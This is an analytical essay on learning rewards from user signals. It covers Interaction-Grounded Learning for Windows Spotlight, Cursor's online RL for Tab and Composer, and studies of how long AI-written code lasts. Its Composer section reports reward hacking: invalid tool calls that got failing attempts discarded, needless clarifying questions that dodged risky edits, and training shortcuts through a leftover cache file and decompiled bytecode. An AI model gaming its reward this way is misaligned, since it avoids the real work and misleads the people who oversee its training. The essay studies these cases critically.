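The eBay researchers had to set in advance the reward for a star rating or a matching search word. Engineers at Microsoft faced a similar decision with a service that recommends images to Windows users, which Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies as Windows Spotlight. A user can click an image, like it, dislike it or do nothing, and it is not obvious how many clicks should offset a dislike. The service used a hand-built reward that combined several signals. According to AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), product engineers and data scientists had developed this reward over many years of trial and error.

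*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, by Jessica Maghakian and five colleagues, describes an algorithm that infers most of these meanings from the data. The context is the user and the action is the image. In tests on Microsoft's data, the algorithm did about as well as the hand-built reward, but only after the researchers specified that a dislike is bad.

### What a click leaves out

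Lu, Zhang and Ma (2018), in *Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, studied people reading news on mobile devices in a laboratory. They found that clicks did not align with readers' preferences. Those preferences also changed often, so the researchers distinguished between preferences before reading an article, after reading it, and at the end of the session. Maghakian and colleagues cite this study as finding that 15% of the time readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked.

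Comparing clicks with a reader's stated interests doesn't show whether the reader was satisfied either. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) made this comparison for 698 news readers. The category that a reader clicked most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases. But on average, only 23% of the categories that a reader either listed or clicked most were in both groups. People can enjoy articles outside their stated interests, so this gap doesn't measure regret.

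The same signal can also mean different things from different people. Maghakian and colleagues cite one study in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube videos. Time spent on a page also depends on its topic, length and readability. A reward with fixed weights doesn't account for these differences.

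### Learning without seeing a reward

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) defines a version of the contextual bandit in which the learner observes feedback $y$, such as a click, a gesture or a recording of brain activity, but never receives a reward. The latent reward $r$ is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and regret is measured in $r$.

The learner has to find a policy and a decoder, a function that converts feedback into an estimated reward. It can't simply look for the pair with the highest estimated reward, because a decoder that gives every signal a 1 would always win. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the improvement over a policy that chooses at random. They assume that feedback depends only on whether the user is satisfied, and show that the estimated improvement is then

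$$\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{random}})\big)\,\Delta.$$

Here $V$ is a policy's true average reward, and $\Delta$ is the decoder's average output for satisfied users minus its average output for dissatisfied ones. A decoder that always outputs 1 has $\Delta=0$ and gains nothing.

The best policy paired with the correct decoder can still score well, but so can the worst policy paired with a decoder that mistakes satisfaction for dissatisfaction and vice versa. Suppose each user likes exactly one of ten images, so random choice satisfies 10% of users. The correct pair scores $(1-0.1)\times 1=0.9$. The backward pair never satisfies anyone and scores $(0-0.1)\times(-1)=0.1$, so the learner picks the correct pair. With two images, random choice satisfies half of the users and both pairs score 0.5. The method therefore requires that random choice fail most of the time.

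The assumption about feedback is too strong for recommendations because it requires all users to express satisfaction in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues replace it with a weaker one: given the user and their satisfaction, the feedback does not depend on which item the system showed. Users may differ, but each user must have a consistent way of signaling satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction across all content. AIhub illustrates this with a dog that wags its tail when pleased and a cat that wags its tail when outraged, both of which the algorithm can learn from because each animal is consistent.

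### Guessing which image the user saw

The decoder relies on an indirect test, which is whether the feedback would help someone who knows the user guess which image the system showed. Feedback from a user who was indifferent to every image would help little, so if the feedback does help, the user must have reacted to that image in particular.

The prior $P(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the system shows image $a$ to user $x$, and the posterior $P(a\mid y,x)$ is the probability that it showed image $a$ given the feedback. Bayes' rule gives

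$$P(a\mid y,x)=P(a\mid x)\,\frac{P(y\mid a,x)}{P(y\mid x)}.$$

The next step splits $P(y\mid a,x)$ according to the user's satisfaction $r$. By assumption, the image affects the feedback only through satisfaction, so

$$P(y\mid a,x)=\sum_r P(y\mid r,x)\,P(r\mid a,x).$$

Substituting this and applying Bayes' rule again gives

$$P(a\mid y,x)=\sum_r P(r\mid y,x)\,\frac{P(r\mid a,x)\,P(a\mid x)}{P(r\mid x)}.$$

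The factor $P(r\mid y,x)$ is the unknown meaning of the feedback. To recover it, Maghakian and colleagues make two more assumptions. One is that users are indifferent ($r=0$) to more than half of what a random policy shows them. The other is that each signal from a given user always comes from the same state of satisfaction, so the feedback reveals that state exactly. If the user was indifferent, only one term of the sum remains:

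$$P(a\mid y,x)=\frac{P(r=0\mid a,x)\,P(a\mid x)}{P(r=0\mid x)}\le 2P(a\mid x).$$

The inequality holds because $P(r=0\mid a,x)$ is at most 1 and $P(r=0\mid x)$ is more than one half. Conditioning on indifference therefore can't more than double an image's probability. When the posterior is more than twice the prior, the user must have cared about the image.

Suppose the system chooses among ten equally likely images, so each has a prior of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2. A user clicks on a photograph, and its posterior is 0.35. This is above the threshold, so the decoder treats the click as meaningful. Another user clicks on the same photograph, but the posterior is only 0.12, perhaps because this person clicks on nearly everything. The decoder then gives the click a reward of 0.

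A rare signal is not necessarily meaningful. If a user accidentally clicks on one in a thousand images, regardless of what the image shows, a click leaves the posterior at 0.1.

The posterior comes from a classifier trained to predict the image from the user and the feedback. The classifier improves as data arrives, and a standard contextual bandit algorithm learns from the decoded rewards. As the policy improves, users become satisfied more often, and indifference may no longer be the usual state. The algorithm therefore weights its data by inverse propensities, so that the classifier learns as if the system had chosen images at random.

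Maghakian and colleagues tested the decoder on 100 simulated users who responded to each action with one of 100 words. Half of the words meant approval and half meant disapproval, but these meanings were reversed for half of the users. The algorithm sorted both the words and the users into the correct groups without access to any rewards.

### Why dislikes need a label

The test shows that a user reacted to an image, but not whether the reaction was good or bad. With two states of satisfaction, every meaningful signal counts as a 1. People ignore most of what a recommender shows them, so strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval. A dislike with a posterior of 0.35 then earns the same reward as a like, and the policy learns to show images that users dislike. Maghakian and colleagues first noticed this in Microsoft's production data, where the two-state version sometimes maximised signals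 that were obviously negative.

They added a third state, with rewards of 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. The mathematics alone can't tell 1 from −1, because swapping the two leaves the posterior unchanged. The designer has to name a known-negative signal, one that dissatisfied users sometimes send and satisfied users never do. For the image service, this was the dislike button. The decoded reward is then

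$$\hat r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } P(a\mid y,x)\le 2P(a\mid x),\\ -1/q & \text{if it is higher and the signal is known to be negative},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the share of dissatisfied reactions that carry the known-negative signal. The designer has to choose a value for $q$.

The division by $q$ compensates for dissatisfied users who don't press the dislike button. Suppose a user presses dislike for one in five of the images they dislike and skips the other four, so $q=0.2$. The dislike earns −5, while each skip that passes the test wrongly earns 1. If all four skips pass, the five rewards add up to −1, or −0.2 on average. This is much closer to zero than the true value of −1, but it is still below the 0 for an image the user ignores, so the policy learns to avoid such images.

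In a simulation with the same proportions, dissatisfied users skipped 80% of the time and pressed dislike 20% of the time. The two-state version alternated between pleasing and displeasing users, whereas the three-state version learned what they liked and never tried to displease them. When users pressed dislike less often, the three-state version learned more slowly but eventually performed just as well. These simulated users were easier to interpret than real ones because each signal came from only one state. The readers who clicked on articles they strongly disliked would break this rule if they also clicked on articles they enjoyed.

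### A simulation with Facebook news

Maghakian and colleagues also built a simulation from Facebook posts published between May and November 2016 by five American news organisations: ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and The New York Times. Each organisation had its own type of reader, which served as the context, and the action was the post to show. The algorithm used the angry reaction as its known-negative signal.

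It competed with two bandits that had fixed rewards. One was rewarded for any emoji reaction other than a like, and the other for comments. These rewards were based on formulas Facebook had used, including one that valued emoji reactions five times as highly as likes.

Readers of CBS News and CNN expressed dissatisfaction through many different emoji, so the bandit using the emoji reward showed them posts they disliked. The comment reward worked for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and The New York Times. Only the three-state algorithm consistently chose posts that all five groups enjoyed.

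This shows how a fixed reward can serve one group at another's expense, but it is weak evidence about actual Facebook readers. The researchers had no record of satisfaction, so they estimated it from the reactions to each post and the differences between the news organisations. They then generated feedback that depended only on reader type and this estimate, which is what their algorithm assumes. They also gave all readers of the same organisation one communication style, although real readers of The New York Times may use the angry reaction in several ways.

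### Tests on Microsoft's data

The image service has hundreds of millions of users, and the evaluation covered millions of logged interactions. The table gives each policy's feedback relative to a baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value of 1.05 means 5% more feedback than the baseline.

| Policy | Baseline | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Hand-built reward | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
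| Three-state | Hand-built reward | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
| Three-state | Second test | 1.010 (1.000–1.020) | 1.026 (1.006–1.049) | 0.918 (0.890–0.955) |
| Click-only bandit | Second test | 0.979 (0.968–0.990) | 0.959 (0.935–0.977) | 1.311 (1.234–1.348) |

The two-state version increased dislikes by about 34% and reduced likes by about 5%. Both intervals exclude 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

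The three-state version performed about as well as the hand-built reward. All three of its intervals include 1, the value for no change, though the interval for dislikes is wide, from 25% fewer to 27% more. Maghakian and colleagues call the two policies equivalent when they present these results, but write in their discussion that their method outperforms the hand-built reward. Microsoft Research repeats the stronger claim. According to the conference slides for *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, the method matched the existing policy on positive signals and beat it on negative ones. The table doesn't support the claim about negative signals, because the estimate for dislikes is 7% higher than the baseline.

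Matching the hand-built reward would still be useful, since that reward had taken years to develop. According to the slides, the existing policy had also trained on significantly more data.

The second test used data from different dates and compared the three-state version with a bandit that counted each click as a reward of 1. The figures for both policies seem to be relative to a common baseline that the paper doesn't name. The paper describes the click-only bandit as the baseline, which can't be right because that bandit's own figures would then all be 1. The two policies can still be compared. The three-state version received about 30% fewer dislikes than the click-only bandit (0.918 compared with 1.311), more likes and slightly more clicks. The result on clicks is surprising because the other bandit was trained only on clicks, and Maghakian and colleagues take it as evidence for the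 three-state model.

Microsoft Research describes the experiment as "deployed" in Windows Spotlight, but the reported evaluation used logged data, so it can't show how people would respond to several weeks of images from the new policy. Without a direct measure of satisfaction, the researchers counted more clicks and likes and fewer dislikes as an improvement. But the algorithm was supposed to infer what those signals meant, and a policy that increased clicks by choosing misleading images could have looked successful.

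### What later theory adds

Maghakian and colleagues gave no guarantee on how fast their algorithm learns. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides the first such guarantee for feedback that differs between users. Its model returns to two states of satisfaction, so the guarantee doesn't cover the problem with dislikes. The model does allow a user to enjoy the same item on some occasions and not on others.

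Their proof needs satisfaction to be rare overall but common enough for the best item. Let $M$ be an upper limit on the sum of a user's chances of being satisfied by each of $K$ items, and let $\theta$ be a lower limit on the chance for the best item. The conditions are

$$M<\frac K2,\qquad \theta>\frac{M}{K-M}.$$

The decoder gives a reward of 1 when the posterior under random choice is at least $\theta/M$. With ten images, $M=2$ and $\theta=0.8$, this is 0.4. If the user was not satisfied, the posterior is at most $1/(K-M)=0.125$, so the decoder never gives a reward by mistake. If the best image satisfied the user, the posterior is at least $0.8/2=0.4$, so the decoder always gives the reward. It may miss satisfaction with other images. An image that pleases the user 30% of the time has a posterior of at most $0.3/(0.8+0.3)$, or about 0.27, even when the user is satisfied. But the decoder's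 reward estimate is still highest for the best image, because it is exact for that image and never too high for the others.

With a fixed threshold, a small error in the classifier's estimate of the posterior can flip the reward. If the true value is 0.40 and the estimate is 0.39, the reward drops from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues replace the step with a ramp. In the example, the reward rises linearly from 0 at a posterior of 0.2625 to 1 at 0.4, so an estimate of 0.39 earns 0.93.

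With the ramp, regret provably grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. Part of this regret comes from an initial period of random choices, which the algorithm needs to train the classifier. A commercial service would have to show its users random images during that period unless it already had suitable data.

One of their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed what it was. It then saw a picture of the next digit if the guess was correct and of the previous digit if it was wrong, so the meaning of the picture depended on the original digit. After 60,000 rounds, the better of their two algorithms recognised 90.3% of new digits with the ramp and 89.4% with the step. The standard deviation across four runs was about 4 percentage points, so the experiment can't establish a difference this small, although Zhang and colleagues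 describe the ramp's advantage as clear.

Another experiment tested written feedback. The learner chose one of five answers to each of 20,000 questions, then received a comment from a simulated user. A large language model wrote one good answer to each question, and a much smaller one wrote four bad ones. The large model was also instructed to write the comments so that they sounded satisfied or dissatisfied. The learner's choices improved as it received more comments. Real users are less dependable, since they may criticise a correct answer or politely accept a bad one.

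### Conversations with several steps

A booking assistant may ask a question, read the reply and then make a reservation. Its first action changes what it sees next, so the bandit assumption no longer holds. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such tasks, provided that satisfaction depends only on the last step and the user gives feedback at the end.

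With the extra steps, an assistant that has misunderstood the user may reach a point where every available reply is equally bad. The user's feedback then doesn't indicate which reply the assistant chose, so the posterior is the same for all of them. The learner can recognise this situation but can't determine how bad it is, so the designer has to supply a value for it, such as a reward of 0 for any conversation that ends in "I don't know".

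The regret bound grows as $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for a single step. Over a million conversations, these factors are about 32,000 and 10,000. The increase comes from learning how to reach each possible final situation often enough to collect feedback there.

In a simulation with three steps, the feedback had its normal meaning for 70% of users and the reverse for the rest. The algorithm reached an average reward of about 0.7, close to the maximum of 0.729. On about 3,700 restaurant and cinema booking dialogues, its average reward was 0.95 out of 1. Those dialogues had only two steps, and a language model had written the wrong choices, such as bookings with inaccurate details. The theory assumes that an action leads to the same next situations, with the same probabilities, for every user. A clarifying question that helps one person but annoys another would break this assumption.

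### When the same signal depends on the content

All the methods for differing users assume that an item affects a user's feedback only through the user's satisfaction (in the multi-step version, the final situation may also affect it). Some violations of this assumption are harmless. For example, a user might click on the landscapes they enjoy and press like on the animals they enjoy. Both signals make the image easier to guess, and the decoder correctly gives both a reward of 1.

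The decoder fails when content draws a reaction for a reason other than satisfaction. Suppose two of ten images show Italy, and a user planning a holiday clicks only on those two to find out where they were taken, but has no interest in the photographs themselves. Each of the two images then has a posterior of 0.5 after a click, well above the threshold of 0.2, so the decoder wrongly classifies the click as satisfaction and the policy shows more images of Italy. Clickbait can cause the same error if readers click on a misleading headline and then leave without pressing dislike.

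The known-negative signal can also mislead the algorithm. A reader may value an article about a corruption scandal but press the angry reaction because the scandal angers them. If the designer has set $q$ to 0.2, this reader's approval can enter the data as a reward of −5.

Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content. They write that the problem has no workable solution if this dependence can take any form, but they hope a limited form will be manageable. They also suggest that some services may need more than three states of satisfaction. Extra states would not help with the changes that Lu and colleagues observed, because the decoder assigns one state to each recommendation and so can't represent an article that a reader wanted before opening it and regretted afterwards.

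## Code suggestions trained on what programmers accept and reject

Unlike a service that recommends images, a program that suggests code has the option of showing nothing. Cursor, made by Anysphere, is a code editor with built-in language models. After every typed character or cursor movement, its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In bandit terms, the context is the current state of the code, and the action is either showing a suggestion or showing nothing.

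*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains Tab on its users' reactions. Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. The performance figures for both products are Cursor's own, and its posts don't include the data behind them.

### A reward that makes silence worthwhile

Unwanted suggestions distract programmers. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next, and then it is better to suggest nothing. Jain illustrates Cursor's solution with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion.

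The same method works for any threshold $\tau$ that the designer chooses. Let $p$ be the probability that the programmer will accept a suggestion. If acceptance earns $1-\tau$ and rejection earns $-\tau$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$p(1-\tau)-(1-p)\tau=p-\tau.$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above $\tau$, so the best policy shows a suggestion only then. If several suggestions are possible, the policy considers the one with the highest $p$. With Jain's numbers, $\tau$ is 0.25, so showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.15, while showing one with a 10% chance gives −0.15.

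Only the ratio of the two rewards matters, so 3 and −1 would give the same threshold. With this ratio, a rejected suggestion does a third as much harm as an accepted one does good. The designer has to judge this, because the log doesn't record how much harm a distraction does. Choices between pairs of suggestions wouldn't help either. As with the summaries, they can't show whether the better option is good enough to use.

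Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and hide its weaker suggestions. Jain cites Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), which analyses 66,329 logged interactions, also recommends removing suggestions that programmers are likely to reject. Cursor chose to train the model that writes the suggestions, because that model already represents the code in far more detail than a few features can. GitHub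 has since used reinforcement learning on Copilot's completion model, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

### One step of the policy gradient

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters to raise its average reward fastest. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the average reward in context $x$ is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)$. Because the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times the gradient of $\ln\pi_\theta$,

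$$\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\big[r(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions that the policy itself chooses, so Cursor can estimate it from Tab's latest actions. For each logged action, the algorithm calculates the change to the policy that would make that action more likely and multiplies the change by the reward, so accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

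Suppose a policy has one possible suggestion in some context and shows it half of the time. A single parameter $\theta$ controls this probability through $\pi=\sigma(\theta)$. An acceptance raises $\theta$ by 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, a rejection lowers it by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and silence leaves it unchanged (all multiplied by a small step size). If programmers accept the suggestion 40% of the time, the average change per round is

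$$0.5\,(0.4\times0.375-0.6\times0.125)=0.0375,$$

so the policy shows the suggestion more often. With an acceptance rate of 10%, the average change is −0.0375 and the policy shows it less often.

In general, the average change is $\pi(1-\pi)(p-\tau)$, which is tiny when the policy almost never shows the suggestion. At $\pi=0.01$ it is about 25 times smaller than at $\pi=0.5$. This is the exploration problem from the first section. If Tab stops making a certain kind of suggestion and programmers later start to want it, Tab will collect almost no evidence that their preferences have changed.

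The formula also requires on-policy data for each update, meaning feedback on actions chosen by the policy being updated. After an update, the logged actions are from the previous policy, which chose them with different probabilities. Inverse propensity weights could correct for this in principle, but the correction is unstable for long outputs. If a suggestion has 20 tokens and the new policy makes each of them 10% more likely, the reaction to that suggestion gets a weight of $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7, and a few such reactions could dominate the update.

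Cursor instead releases each new version to users and collects their reactions to it. When Jain wrote the post, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 million arrive in each cycle. According to Jain, most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements, and release a new model only every few months.

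### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

Jain reports that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. The post doesn't give the accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The table assumes a previous accept rate of 20% and applies the simplified reward.

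| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accept rate | 20% | 25.6% |
| Accepted | 200 | 202 |
| Not accepted | 800 | 588 |
| Total reward | −50 | +5 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the 212 unwanted suggestions that programmers no longer see. The new model may not write better code. Dropping 210 suggestions that nobody would have accepted would by itself have raised the accept rate by 27%. The model probably also dropped some suggestions that programmers would have accepted and offset them with others that they did accept, but the number can't be calculated from the two percentages.

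A rise of 28 percentage points would be much larger, bringing the accept rate in the example to 48% and nearly doubling the number of accepted suggestions. But the post's chart presents the results as percentage improvements, which fits the relative reading better. Jain doesn't say how Cursor compared the two models, give a margin of error or report whether programmers finished their work sooner.

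Trivial suggestions can also produce a high accept rate. Programmers will accept nearly every closing bracket, but each one saves only a single keystroke. This may be why Cursor's real reward depends partly on size. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses a different main measure, the share of all symbols in the code that came from completions. It also cites evidence that the accept rate correlates strongly with how productive programmers believe they are.

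### An agent that takes many steps

Composer receives an instruction, such as a request for a new login page, then reads files, runs commands and edits code until it ends the task. Unlike a model writing a summary, it must respond to the results of each step, such as error messages and unexpected file contents, so training it is reinforcement learning in the wider sense, not a bandit problem.

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described an extra stage that learns from Cursor's users, because a simulation can imitate a computer much more easily than the person using it. The cycle takes about five hours:

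1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to check for serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or close to it. Jackson and colleagues say the learning signal is still noisy and requires large batches, and that older data would increase the risk of overoptimisation.

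Much of the noise comes from having only one attempt at each task. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about Composer 2, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a simulation can repeat the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns 1, subtracting the average of 0.75 gives successes a reward of 0.25 and failures a reward of −0.75, so a failure on an easy task counts heavily. With a real user there is no such average, so a failure could mean a bad attempt or a hard task. A bad attempt also wastes the user's time. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, adds that the model has to be good before this stage begins, because people won't use a bad model and it would get no feedback.

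A single reward also has to cover a whole session, which can include hundreds of commands. One call to a nonexistent tool has almost no effect on the final result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct such mistakes individually. The trainers insert a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and record how it changes the model's probabilities for that step. They then train the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

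Cursor has not published the full reward for the live stage. Cassano says only that it uses signals of whether the user was "happy or sad" about the output. Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These effects are small, apart from the one on speed. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. If Composer had started from the same rate, a relative drop of 3.13% would have lowered that rate to 44.6%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users, a margin of error or how long an edit had to remain to count. The first two measures may be part of the reward, and a model usually improves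 on what its training rewards, as the eBay translation model did with buyers' search words.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer avoided bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

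The policy gradient can produce this behaviour without any plan to cheat. On a hard task, most attempts with working calls fail, and each failure makes similar attempts less likely. Attempts with a broken call are dropped from the data, so training never makes them less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to one, probability shifts from working calls to broken ones. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

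In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and asking a question carried no penalty. Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed one earns −1 and a question earns 0. A question then has the higher expected reward whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of success. If the user's answer leaves the chance below 50%, Composer does better to ask another question, because the reward doesn't include a penalty for the time the user spends answering.

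This has the same structure as Tab's reward for silence. Zero is a reasonable value for silence in Tab because a user who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, whereas someone who has asked Composer for a change is still waiting for it. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, nothing pushed the model back towards editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, although Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change.

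Later versions have found other shortcuts in simulated training. In one type of task, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and asks Composer 2.5 to rebuild it. The model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature, which lists its inputs and outputs. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor discovered these cases with automated monitoring tools.

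### Does a higher reward mean a better model?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that real users make it harder to get away with. They write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", increasing it leads by definition to a better model. They treat each attempted hack as a bug report that helps them improve the training.

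The first claim is true, but only because it assumes a reward that captures everything users want. Such a reward would be safe to maximise, but both of Cursor's examples show that its reward didn't meet this condition. Users who received a broken tool call presumably weren't satisfied, but the system discarded those examples before their reactions could count. In the other example, the reward itself favoured asking unnecessary questions.

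The comparison with bug reports is more useful, because Cursor repaired both faults. But Cursor's staff found the decline in editing because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, not because the reward revealed it. This approach can catch a fault that changes a number someone already watches. It is much less likely to catch a security hole in code that works today.

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the reward can reflect only what the programmer notices in that time. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce rarer but clearer feedback, since the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But even a complete result can hide problems that appear months later, and these may affect a colleague who maintains the code and never gave feedback.

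### What happens after the Tab key

Programmers often accept code that they don't keep. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers who used an editor extension. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Most completions ended up either almost unchanged or completely gone.

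A reward based on the Tab key would count all of these as successes. If 31% of acceptances ended this way and Cursor treated them as rejections, the expected reward for a suggestion would fall from $p-0.25$ to $0.69p-0.25$. A suggestion would then need a 36% chance of acceptance to be worth showing, instead of 25%. The true correction is probably different, because Liang and colleagues could include only completions whose later history they could trace, and they didn't study Cursor's model.

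Some programmers accept a completion in order to rework it. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) found that, after accepting an AI edit, developers asked for another edit to the same code more than 10% of the time. Programmers can also accept a suggestion without pressing Tab. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) recorded 71 cases in which students accepted a suggestion by typing some or all of it themselves. In 53 of them, the student completed the suggestion by hand and then immediately changed it. A reward based only on the Tab key would count those 53 suggestions as rejected.

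### Code that stays in the project

Checking whether an edit stays in the code, as Composer does, is a stricter test than checking whether the programmer pressed a key to accept it, but code that stays can still be faulty. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months. Later commits changed or removed lines written by agents at 1.11 times the rate for human lines (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there is no clear difference in how long the code lasted.

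The reasons for the changes did differ. Agents' lines underwent corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixes, at 1.49 times the rate of human lines (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. Automated scans of source code as it entered the project also found 1.51 times as many high-severity security weaknesses per line in agents' code as in human code. A reward for lasting code would barely reflect these problems, because the great majority of lines in both groups never needed a bug fix.

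In other measurements, agents' code lasts longer than human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that, across 215 projects, later commits changed agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate for human-written lines when each accepted contribution counted equally. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same projects in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to test how far such results depend on the method. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code being changed earlier than human code when the analysis treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when it accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same project.

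Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. They too found no significant difference in how long the code lasted, but the result on corrective maintenance depended on how they identified bug fixes. Keyword rules agreed with human labels much less than language models did (a kappa of 0.38, compared with 0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their check of 100 commits gave a kappa of 0.94, but only one author supplied the human labels. The higher rate of bug fixes is therefore uncertain. The security result doesn't depend on these labels. It is also consistent with *SWE-chat*, which found that commits from sessions in which the user left all the coding to the agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone.

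Only one of these studies, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), measures the effect of Cursor itself. It compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added far more code at first, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Much of the rise came from having more code. After controlling for size, the study found no significant effect on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before the company described either training method, and could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study therefore can't show whether training on users' reactions made the code better or worse.

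Cursor could add later bug fixes to Composer's reward, but this would conflict with its need for on-policy data. A model that changes every five hours would go through 864 updates in 180 days, so bugs found in its code after that time would come from a version that no longer exists. The company could instead train a reward model to predict future bugs from the code alone. The reward model would score code within the five-hour cycle, but Composer could then learn to write code that scores well without being reliable.

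## Social media feeds that rank by engagement

Cursor had to decide how many accepted suggestions make up for one rejected suggestion. Engineers of a social media feed make the same kind of decision for many reactions at once. A user may like a post, share it, comment on it, respond with an angry emoji or pause on it for a few seconds, and the engineers must give each reaction a value in the ranking formula. The values Facebook chose in 2017 and 2018 rewarded arguments as well as friendly conversations, and the company spent several years changing them.

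### From predicted reactions to a score

Users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A typical system removes clearly illegal posts, selects a set of candidates for each user and ranks them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking formula as a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

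$$s(x,a)=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{reaction } k\mid x,a).$$

Here $x$ is the user, $a$ is a post and $w_k$ is the weight of reaction $k$. The full formula often has hundreds more terms.

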